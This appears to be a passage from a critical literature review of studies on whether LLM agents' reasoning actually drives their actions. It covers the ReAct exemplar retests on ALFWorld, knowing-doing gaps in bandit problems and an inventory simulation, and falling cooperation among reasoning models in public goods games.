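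### Do the thoughts matter?

Putting all the thoughts before the actions in the prompt helped every model except Claude. This is decent evidence that thoughts don't have to be interleaved with actions. An agent with this prompt still writes out a plan before it acts, so the result doesn't show that thoughts are unnecessary.

With empty placebo advice in place of real guidance, GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well as before, and both versions of GPT-4 did slightly better. But a placebo can lower a score only if the original thoughts were raising it, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613 did better with no thoughts at all than with the original ones. Only GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude did better with ReAct than without thoughts, and they were also the only two that did worse with the placebo. Claude dropped from 34 wins to 18. This is what one would expect if content matters wherever thoughts help, though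 only two models show the pattern, and the differences for GPT-3.5-Instruct are small.

The high scores with failed commands may be due to a lack of thoughts in the prompt, which is a simpler explanation than learning from mistakes. The full prompt that Bhambri and colleagues print for this condition contains no thoughts, although a shortened illustration elsewhere in the paper shows one. If they used the printed prompt, this is the no-thought condition with two errors added, and GPT-4-0613's two best scores, 70% and 60%, both came from prompts without thoughts.

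Bhambri and colleagues also write that failed commands in the prompt, explained or not, improve the performance of the GPT models. This was roughly true for GPT-3.5-Instruct in the preprint, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), where the model scored 44.7% with ReAct and 47% and 44.7% with the two failure prompts. The final version raises the ReAct score to 50.7%, above both failure prompts.

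### What the agents wrote

All twelve changes were to the exemplars, so the study tests the agents' own thoughts only if those thoughts also changed. An appendix includes some of these thoughts from a game in which the agent has to put a pencil on a shelf after seeing an exemplar about an apple.

With the thoughts gathered at the start, the agent wrote a proper plan for finding the pencil, including a guess that it would be in a desk or drawer or on a shelf. With the anonymised exemplar, it copied the general wording and wrote about finding "the object" instead of a pencil. It won both games. In the second, it must have taken the target from the task description, since its thought didn't name the pencil. With explained failures, it wrote its own explanations, such as "Nothing happens because I am not at shelf 1", and won again.

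At least in these examples, then, the changes to the exemplars also appeared in the agents' thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues add that in all their settings the models replicated the steps in the exemplars, and wrote no thoughts when the exemplars had none. An agent with placebo exemplars presumably wrote the placebo advice too. But the appendix shows no thoughts for the placebo, the reordered sentences or the unexplained failures, so readers can't check what the agents wrote in the placebo condition, which matters most.

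Even if the agents copied the placebo, the exemplar and the thought changed together, so a drop in success could come from either change. A swap test would separate the two effects.

The appendix also shows an agent with the original ReAct prompt losing the pencil game. While holding the pencil, it wrote "The shelf 1 is empty, so I need to find another shelf", and then rejected the second shelf because there was a mug on it. These thoughts may have made the agent leave a usable shelf, in which case its actions depended on its reasoning and the reasoning was bad. Or it may have tried to put the pencil down with a badly formed command, and then invented a reason for the failure. The appendix leaves out the commands, so either explanation is possible.

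A sensible thought is little help if the agent can't turn it into a command the game accepts, and both models often gave invalid commands. After a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct's next command was invalid 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's about 80% of the time.

### Similarity, or a missing command?

The last row of the table is the main evidence for the similarity explanation. When both exemplars came from another type of task, every model won between 0 and 6.6% of its games. Bhambri and colleagues regard this as a key result, because the task types share up to 80% of their actions and an agent that reasons should be able to solve one type after seeing examples of another.

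The other 20% may be the problem. For the GPT models, the prompt consists of a one-line introduction, the two exemplars and the new task. There is no list of commands, so the agent can learn their exact form only from the exemplars. Bhambri and colleagues paired the types arbitrarily, and in five of the six pairings the exemplars have no reason to include a command the new task requires:

| New task | Exemplars | Command probably missing |
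|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine under a lamp | put |
| Clean | Cool | clean |
| Heat | Put an object somewhere | heat |
| Cool | Put two objects somewhere | cool |
| Examine under a lamp | Clean | use (the lamp) |
| Put two objects somewhere | Heat | none |

The printed thoughts fit this explanation. In the pencil game with two exemplars about lamps, the agent seems to have known what to do but not how to phrase it. It found the pencil and correctly wrote that it now had to put it on a shelf. It then went to the shelves, wrote that it could find no place to put the pencil, and ended up remarking that no household members were available to help.

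The row above supports the same conclusion. One matching exemplar and one from another type show the agent all the commands it needs. With this prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did no worse than with two matching exemplars, and the GPT-4 models lost only four games each. Only GPT-3.5-Instruct did clearly worse, falling from 50.7% to 17.9%.

The synonym test has a worse problem because its printed prompt contains garbled words. The command "open refrigerator 1" appears as "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and "potato" appears as "saucepanato". Evidently an automatic replacement changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" and "pot" to "saucepan" even inside other words. An agent that copied the garbled command could not open the refrigerator, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may reflect this error more than any difficulty with synonyms. The scores of Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct hardly fell, so these models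 presumably worked out the right word.

A further experiment gives the similarity explanation better support. Bhambri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct exemplars about putting one object somewhere and asked it to do the same with two. The task required no new command, only repeating the procedure, yet the model's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Exemplars about heating an object and then putting it away should have been more than enough for a task that only involves putting it away, but success fell from 18% to zero. A missing command can't explain either result, though each covers only one model and one type of game, with about 22 games on average.

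The models of 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on their exemplars. They used them partly for the overall structure of the solution, as Bhambri and colleagues argue, and partly for the exact form of the commands, which the models could not have worked out by reasoning.

### Scores of zero

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands and the harness accepted only bare commands. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser so that all models were held to the same standard. The zero therefore measures whether GPT-4o followed an output format that the prompt didn't state.

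In *ReflAct* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate in the same environment was 76.1% without thoughts and 85.1% with ReAct. The paper also gives some evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. With a small Llama model, thoughts that only restated the goal or described the current state led to worse results than ReAct's thoughts, and also worse results than thoughts that related the state to the goal.

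Claude also scored zero at first. Bhambri and colleagues fixed this by adding an instruction to give one action at a time, always start with the action and leave out extra information. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%, so they used it only for Claude, which means that the models in the table did not all receive the same prompt. The instruction is also odd for a test of thoughts, because it may well have discouraged Claude from writing them.

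Bhambri and colleagues kept the original settings' limit of 100 tokens per reply for all models. This allows only a few sentences, so we can learn little from the retest about models that reason at length before acting.

On WebShop, no model reached 10% with any prompt, compared with PaLM's 40%. Bhambri and colleagues could not obtain the original 500 instructions, so they drew new ones at random. They suggest this may have broken a link between the exemplar and the tasks. But the original exemplar was about buying a deodorant, so it probably didn't resemble most of the original instructions either. Trouble with the format seems at least as likely an explanation. With scores this low, the differences between prompts mean little. Claude's scores of 4% and 2%, for example, represent two successful purchases and one successful purchase out of 50.

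### When the prompt lists the commands

Newer prompts for ALFWorld remove the worst of these problems by listing the commands. The prompt in *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) gives the form of each command, such as "take obj from recep", and tells the model to include a thought and an action in every reply. Instructions now explain the format, but researchers still match exemplars to tasks. This prompt, for example, includes one exemplar of the same type as the task.

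Exemplars that don't match the task can still cause problems. *Reflecting with Two Voices* (2025) describes a ReAct agent, based on Llama 3.1 70B, that had to book a table at a new restaurant in Toronto. Its two fixed exemplars were unrelated to booking. After selecting a table for two, the agent wrote that it should search for Malaysian restaurants, which nobody had asked for, and typed that into the search box instead of clicking the reservation button. The paper attributes the error to the exemplars, but this is a single case, and there is no run with better exemplars for comparison.

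Tool use offers a cleaner way to study format, because developers now train models to request tools in a fixed structure of their own. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule has, which a tool could count. Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose and got the answer wrong. It was right under all five when the prompt already contained the tool's result, so the wording had affected whether the model fetched the information rather than its ability to use it.

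Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure how much this affects comparisons between models. For each pair of models, they calculate the difference in accuracy under every wording and take the range of those differences. On the molecule questions, the median range was 0.17 when models requested tools in plain text and 0.02 when the prompt supplied the results. With a range of 0.17, one model could lead by ten points under one wording and trail by seven under another. Using the models' native format for tool calls removed the detectable effect on these questions, but sensitivity remained in tasks where the tool returns only an intermediate value that the model has to work with.

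A native format isn't always best, though. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compares structured requests with requests in ordinary language on 14 models, and reports a 93% reduction in error with ordinary language. An experiment that uses only one format therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format.

### Rewording the task

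Current models are less sensitive to wording than those in the retest, but the difference depends on the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five rewordings of each task. On τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy. On GAIA, where agents answer questions by browsing the web and running code, the accuracy of several models dropped markedly. Changing the format of dates and the names of data fields did little harm on either.

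Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded request to a service desk still leads to one of a few valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can send the agent off on a different search. This is plausible, but the GAIA agents ran in a ReAct-style loop and the τ-bench agents used structured tool calls, so the harness could also explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. Agents also often gave inconsistent results on repeated runs of an unchanged task, so not every failure after a rewording is due to the wording.

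Results on open-ended tasks can be extremely sensitive to the prompt's wording. In a small pilot in *Read and Ignore* (2026), models had access to an environment but no particular goal. With the original prompt, a Qwen model wrote in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. Two rewordings with the same meaning changed this to 0% and 100%. Each wording had only ten runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain a swing from none to all ten.

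By contrast, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) rotated three phrasings of each step in a procedure and found almost no effect on a much larger Qwen model with thinking switched off. The model scored 0.30 with the phrasings rotated and 0.33 without in one setting, and 0.98 and 0.97 in another. When a second model rewrote the requests more freely, the errors came from a program that matched requests to steps. The agent understood the same rewritten requests when it read them directly.

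*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the synonym test without the garbled commands. It rewords the goals of ALFWorld games rather than the exemplars. "Put a book in sidetable" might become "put a novel in the end table", or a hint that the side table is missing a book. The agent sees the permitted commands at every step, and the harness prompts it again, up to three times, if a reply is in the wrong format. Under these conditions, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored zero in the retest, won 31.4% of the games with their original wording.

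Across 29 kinds of rewording, five models prompted with ReAct lost between 21% and 46% of their success rate. Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop. Qwen3-14B won 77.5% of games when the goal kept the original names and 31.7% when it used synonyms. A few of the synonyms are very rare, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. But even 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms correctly when given a full list of the objects in the game, so unfamiliar words are not the main reason for the failures.

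During play, an agent looking for a novel that comes across a book can't be sure whether the book is its target or whether something labelled "novel" is in an unopened drawer. Kim and colleagues wrote a small program that estimates how likely a better match is to turn up and, once that seems unlikely, replaces the unfamiliar name in the goal with the one the agent has seen. This raised Qwen3-14B's success rate with synonyms from 31.7% to 52.8% without changing the model or how it reasons.

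The same experiment included small models trained by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld itself, where every goal follows one of twelve sentence templates. The best won 95.8% of games with the original goals, more than any prompted model, but 12.1% when the goals used synonyms. It had retained the synonyms' meanings but often failed to pick up the object when it appeared. These agents' success still depends on how closely a task resembles earlier examples, but those examples are now in the training data, so changing the prompt can't replace them.

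## Bandit problems, where correct reasoning precedes a different action

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options that give random rewards, without knowing any option's average reward, and tries to collect as much as possible. Researchers can calculate what a standard rule would choose at every step, then check the agent's reasoning and its action separately. This is harder in a household game, where there is rarely a single right command, so it is difficult to tell whether a bad action followed from bad reasoning or departed from good reasoning. In one bandit experiment, a language model ranked the options correctly about nine times in ten, but after a correct ranking it chose the top option only about a quarter of the time.

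### The upper-confidence-bound rule

An agent that always takes the option with the best average so far may never discover a better one. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. At step t, an option with average reward m and n earlier tries gets the score

m + √(2 ln t / n)

and the agent takes the option with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries an option more often. An untried option has n = 0, which makes its bonus infinite, so the agent tries everything once before it compares averages. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), which states the rule in this form, adds that its regret grows only logarithmically with time. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option.

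Suppose an agent at step 10 has three options:

| Option | Average reward | Tries | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 1.24 | 1.64 |
| C | unknown | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks C. In the experiment described below, the "greedy" choice is the highest-scoring option among those already tried, which here is B. In ordinary usage, the greedy choice would be A, which has the best average.

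### How many options the models tried

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026; first released in April 2025) tested Gemma 2, Google's open-weight models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons, listed all earlier presses and their rewards, and asked for some short step-by-step thinking followed by an action. In the no-thought condition, it asked for only the action. Each model played 64 bandits of 50 steps each.

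With ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models tried 65% of them on average when they wrote thoughts, and the 2B model tried 40%. Without thoughts, all three tried about 25%. Writing thoughts therefore changed what the models did, though there was no placebo to show whether the content of the thoughts mattered. The models did nearly all their exploring in the first ten steps. Schmied and colleagues extended the games to 100 steps for the smallest and largest models, but neither tried more buttons. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

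The 27B model also tried more of the options, almost 90%, when they were labelled with numbers instead of colours. This increase is more than half as large as the increase from writing thoughts, even though the labels don't affect the problem.

The smallest model also showed a cruder bias, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They took short random histories, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and measured the probability of each possible next action. The 2B model favoured the most repeated action 96% of the time, even though another had earned a higher reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time, and tended to favour the action with the highest reward it had seen. The models appear to have produced these probabilities without reasoning first, so the bias is not a result of their reasoning.

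### The knowing-doing gap

Schmied and colleagues take the term "knowing-doing gap" from Paglieri and colleagues (2024) and Ruoss and colleagues (2024). Both papers tested models in games and similar environments and found that a model could describe a task, or the consequences of its actions, and still play badly. Those environments were too complex for the gap to be measured precisely, as it can be in a bandit problem.

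For this test, Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score, and then select an action "according to the computed quantities". They gave it 2,048 tokens per step instead of the usual 256. They left out the smaller models, which couldn't do the calculations reliably enough. A rationale counted as correct if the button with the highest score in the model's calculation also had the highest true score, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. The table shows the results as percentages of all steps.

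| | Greedy choice | Highest-scoring choice | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect rationale | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The main text gives the share of correct rationales as 87%, an appendix gives 89%, and the top row of the table adds up to 90%. The discrepancy makes little difference. After a correct rationale, 64% of choices were greedy, 24% followed the rule, and 12% were something else.

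Only about 6% of choices were right after an incorrect rationale, which suggests that the rationale mattered. But this is a correlation, and some steps may have been easier for both the calculation and the choice. Badly formed commands were not to blame in the ten-button games, since the 27B model gave no invalid actions when it wrote thoughts. They often were to blame when Bhambri and colleagues repeated the household games.

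Under this test's definitions, the failure is narrower than the phrase "knowing-doing gap" suggests. Once the agent has tried every button, the highest score among the tried buttons is also the highest score overall, so the study counts the choice as optimal. Every greedy choice in the table must therefore have been made while at least one button was untried. The model's characteristic error was to leave buttons untried, and it could repeat that error dozens of times in one game. The 64% figure is thus a poor guide to how often the model would depart from its reasoning in other kinds of decision.

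Departing from UCB doesn't always increase regret either. With 20 buttons and only 50 steps, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than the UCB rule, because trying every button uses up many of the steps. In the knowing-doing test, however, the model had instructions to follow the rule, so its greedy choices were errors whether or not they earned high rewards.

### Did the action ignore the thought?

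When the action doesn't match the scores, the model could have reached the right conclusion and then ignored it, or it could have drawn the wrong conclusion from its scores and acted on that. The one response that Schmied and colleagues print is an example of the latter.

In that game, the agent had pressed blue four times and green seven times. The model wrote out the UCB formula and the instruction to choose the button with the highest value. It calculated 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and gave every other button a value of infinity, adding "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest UCB value, and chose green.

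The action contradicts the scores but agrees with the thought's conclusion. Someone who read the thought through its conclusion would have predicted the action, so the action meets the second criterion for a reasoning-based action, that the thought recommends it. The error occurs within the thought, between listing the scores and identifying the highest.

"Knowing" also overstates what the model did here. It got the scores for blue and green wrong (they should have been about 1.58 and 1.62), but the scoring rule only required it to put the untried buttons first. After choosing, the model explained that the formula favours green because more presses make its average more reliable, when in fact more presses reduce the bonus. This explanation came too late to have caused the action, but it suggests that the model had a weak grasp of the rule it had just written down.

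One example can't show how typical this is. Schmied and colleagues compare the scores with the actions, but they don't count how often the model pressed the button named in the sentence between the two. Within the 64%, the model may mostly have reached wrong conclusions and acted on them, or it may often have reached the right one and ignored it.

The prompt may have contributed, because "according to the computed quantities" doesn't specify that the model must choose the button with the highest score, or that an infinite score means "press this now" rather than "no data yet". But the model had itself written that it should choose the highest value. Schmied and colleagues also tried much more forceful prompts, instructing the model to prioritise untried buttons and stating that an infinite score is always better than a finite one. They report similar findings with these prompts but give no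 figures. An unclear final instruction is therefore probably not the main explanation, at least for this model.

A swap test would help settle the matter. An experimenter could keep the scores, change the concluding sentence to "the button with the highest value is yellow, which is untried", and see whether the model presses yellow. If it did, the action would depend on the conclusion, and the place to look for the fault would be the step from scores to conclusion. If it still pressed green, that would be much better evidence of a gap between thought and action. Okcu and colleagues take another approach, estimating a model's beliefs from its internal activations and comparing them with its moves in a grid world.

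### Reinforcement learning as a remedy

Schmied and colleagues tried to correct the models' behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model writes a thought and an action, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the tokens in well-rewarded replies more likely. A reply without a valid action is penalised five points. The researchers trained the 2B and 9B models for 30,000 updates and tested them on bandits not in the training set.

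After training, the 2B model tried 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons, and its regret fell. Its frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent option fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high when there were many repetitions. The results for the 9B model are less clear. According to the main text, training lowered its regret, but according to an appendix, the untrained version did better in the same comparison, perhaps because exploration loses more reward than it gains in a short game.

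The abstract also claims that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence for this is indirect. The test with UCB scores used only the 27B model, while the training results are for the two smaller models. Those results show more exploration and mostly better payoffs, but they don't show whether a model's actions agree more often with its calculations. The training reward doesn't require such agreement, so a reply with unsound reasoning and a lucky button press gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning and the same press.

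The training worked better when the model produced thoughts. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model to give only actions, it barely matched the untrained model with thoughts. Limiting replies to 16 or 64 tokens also led to poor results, while raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

However, a model can learn to explore without writing thoughts if it has good examples to copy. Schmied and colleagues used the UCB rule to generate 1.6 million choices for each type of bandit and trained models to imitate them, either with the calculations written out or with the actions alone. Both versions performed about as well as the rule. It seems that models benefited from written reasoning when discovering a good policy from rewards but did not need it to carry one out.

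The simplest remedy was to make the agent try every button once at the start. This greatly improved results at all three model sizes, and Schmied and colleagues report in the 2025 version of the paper that the 27B model then almost matched the UCB rule. This fits the narrower reading of the gap, because the models chose well once they had no untried buttons left to avoid. A one-point bonus for each new button during reinforcement learning also helped, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

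In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap with a different kind of training. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it with tool calls. They then gave the 7B version a three-option bandit test modelled on that of Schmied and colleagues. Its reasoning was correct in 16.5% of steps, compared with 13.7% for the original Qwen model. After correct reasoning, it chose the right option 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original.

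Wang and colleagues interpret this as a smaller gap between knowing and doing. If so, it is an interesting case of transfer, since the training did not involve bandits. But the test has an obvious problem, because 13.7% is far below the roughly one-third that guessing among three options would score. Perhaps many replies had no usable scores and counted as wrong. Both models failed at the calculation in more than 80% of steps, so failing to calculate correctly is a larger problem here than failing to act on a correct calculation. The comparison also has no model that received similar training without the drafts, so the improvement can't be attributed to planning.

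### Larger and newer models

Gemma 2 27B dates from 2024, so its results may be weak evidence about current models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model on a simpler bandit problem. The agent had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each of 50 rounds, it saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done.

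In 30 runs per model, all three models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. The UCB rule mostly found the better one. The failure is mild, since staying with the worse agent gives up only about five correct answers over 50 rounds, but it shows that premature commitment was not confined to small models. Asking models to explore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In larger experiments, where agents chose which peers to consult, prompting them to balance exploration and exploitation often led to worse results than choosing peers at random.

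Choi and colleagues did not check whether the models' reasoning was correct, so their experiment measures exploration rather than the knowing-doing gap. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests the gap more closely on models from 2026, though not with a bandit problem. Four models managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, showed up only as noisy symptoms. Each weekly order had to include a written rationale, and another language model judged which problems the rationale identified.

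The skill score in the table compares each model's costs with those of two programs. A model scores 0 if its costs equal those of a simple ordering rule that ignores all the symptoms, and 1 if they equal those of a program that sees the same observations as the model and calculates the probability of each hidden problem. A stockout is a week in which demand exceeded the available stock.

| | Hidden problems noticed | Skill score | Stockouts in correctly diagnosed weeks |
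|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models detected problems well, usually in the week they began, yet two of them spent more than the rule that detected none. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed to take the costly actions their correct diagnoses called for. The stockout rate is weak evidence for this, because shortages can result from orders placed weeks earlier. Every model also had more shortages in weeks when it diagnosed the problem correctly than in weeks when it missed it, presumably because severe problems are easier to detect. The stronger evidence is that the models had similar detection rates but very different costs.

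However, a model can diagnose a problem correctly and still reason badly about what to do. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the congestion at the port, but by week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It ordered nothing, writing that it had 104 units in transit and that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. Its decision followed directly from its stated rationale, as the choice of green did in the bandit.

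Unlike Gemma, these models had no rule to apply. The prompt explained the costs and described the possible problems in general terms, but gave no advice on strategy. The program they were competing with had the exact probabilities. Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may therefore come from not knowing how long a blockage lasts or how much protection is worth buying. The rationale is also part of the order, so a model may have settled on the quantity before writing the rationale.

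## Public goods games, where reasoning lowers cooperation

In a public goods game, which economists have long used to study cooperation between people, each player decides whether to keep some money or put it into a shared pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. When GPT-4o played one version, it contributed in 96% of runs if it answered immediately, but in only 33% if it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Unlike a bandit problem, the game has no agreed right answer, because the best choice for a player is not the best choice for the group, so a model also has to decide what to aim for.

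### Why withholding pays

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four. Each player starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The contributions double, and the four players share the result equally. If k of the other three players contribute, a player earns 50(k + 1) points by contributing and 100 + 50k by keeping:

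| Other contributors | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player always earns 50 points more by keeping their 100 points than by contributing them, because a contribution is doubled to 200 and split equally among the four players, which returns only 50 to the contributor. But the other three players also receive 50 each, so every contribution leaves the group 100 points better off. Each player earns 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if all four keep their points.

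### From 96% to 33%

The prompt described these rules and gave the model two options: contribute the points to a group project or "Keep the 100 points for yourself". It did not set a goal. An explanation that the players decide simultaneously was followed by "Everything else, such as preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction, is uncertain." The prompt ended with "Which option do you choose?" Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times.

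To elicit a chain of thought, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list a fixed number of reasoning steps and then a conclusion, and asked again whenever the number of steps was wrong. Five or six steps lowered the cooperation rate by about 60%, and adding more steps changed little. In one five-step reply, the model clarified its objective, analysed the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and finished by accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to maximise its own points.

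The reflection condition kept the model's first answer in the conversation and added the prompt "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This reduced cooperation by 57.7%. That must be a relative drop, to roughly 40%, because with 100 runs per condition a drop in percentage points would be a whole number. At a cooperation rate of 96%, two independent first answers would differ only about 8% of the time, but more than half of the final answers differed from the first ones, so something after the first answer clearly changed the choice.

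Something other than the reasoning may have lowered cooperation. The request directs the model's attention to outcomes, and asking for a second response can suggest that the first was wrong. Kim, Baldi and McAleer found that models prompted to criticise their answers sometimes abandoned correct ones. A neutral request to answer again would have helped to separate these effects. The chain-of-thought condition also lacks a placebo or swap test to show whether the content of the steps mattered.

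### Other models and games

Li and Shirado then compared models with native thinking to models without it, across five families. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in the public goods game and in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, which double in value for the recipient.

| Without / with thinking | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma |
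|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Cooperation was lower with thinking in every pair. The thinking models also gave away less in the dictator game, where the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner. However, the first three rows compare separately trained models, so thinking is not the only difference. The Claude and Qwen rows isolate the effect of thinking better because each compares one model with thinking off and on. With thinking on, Claude made 6 fewer contributions and Qwen's fell from 64 to zero, so the effect of reasoning evidently depends on the model.

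The results for punishment are less consistent than those for cooperation. In three further games, a model could give up points to penalise someone for selfish behaviour. When a player had taken points from a third party, o1 punished that player in 59 runs, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. But the thinking versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished such players slightly more often than the non-thinking versions did, and they also demanded higher offers before agreeing to a split of 100 points. The abstract's claim that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement is therefore too strong.

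In the last experiment, groups of four agents played ten rounds. The experiment covered every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, with 100 runs per mix. Groups with only GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, and groups with only o1 agents averaged 740. These figures appear to be gains above the starting points, since a group that always contributed would gain 4,000.

In groups that mixed o1 and GPT-4o, o1 earned more by keeping its own points and sharing in GPT-4o's contributions, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed a little more. In evenly split groups, the cooperation rate began at 57.5% and settled below 50%, so o1's influence on GPT-4o was stronger than GPT-4o's influence on o1.

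### Repeated games with rewards and punishments

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and chose a contribution c_i between 0 and 20. Its payoff from this stage was

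π_i = (20 − c_i) + 1.6 · Σc_j / N

where Σc_j is the total contribution in its group and N is the number of members. If all seven agents joined the same group, each token contributed returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor.

In one of the two groups, members could then spend one token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking away three. The game is based on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, and the human figures in the table come from that experiment. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

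| | Mean contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
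| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The four models without native thinking all sustained cooperation. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions collapsed to zero, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched between contributing and withholding, and o3-mini at lower effort settings kept giving about half its tokens whatever happened.

Only the o3-mini rows vary the amount of reasoning within a single model, and in them more reasoning went with higher contributions, which complicates the claim in the paper's title. This evidence is weak, because high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview had one run each, compared with five for the others. Although contributions rose, the agents' average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round, perhaps because they also punished each other more.

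The experiment also lacks a true no-thought condition, because the prompt asked every model to justify its decisions. The justifications differ less than the behaviour suggests. In a group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Llama was wrong about the shared pool, because contributing 20 tokens returns only about 4.6 to the contributor when all seven agents are in the group. Contributing could raise its payoff only by attracting rewards or encouraging others to contribute, which it also mentioned. In this example, Llama seems to have made an arithmetic error rather than given less weight to its own payoff.

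### Predicting the other player

A different kind of thought made GPT-4 more cooperative. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players choose between football and ballet. If they choose the same activity, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing.

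GPT-4 answered with a single token, so it had no room to reason, and always chose the option it preferred. Against a partner that alternated between the two options, it scored 10 and 0 in turn, averaging 5 points per round. Alternating in step with the partner would have averaged 8.5. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards. As with Gemma in the bandit problem, the model could produce the relevant information but didn't use it when choosing.

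They then used a prompt they call social chain of thought, which made the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate from round five. *Position* (2024) gives an example of such a prompt, in which the question begins "Given that you predict the other player will choose Option J". This format would make a swap test easy, because an experimenter would only need to change J to the other option. The improvement in play suggests that the model's choice would change too, but inserting a wrong prediction would test this much more directly.

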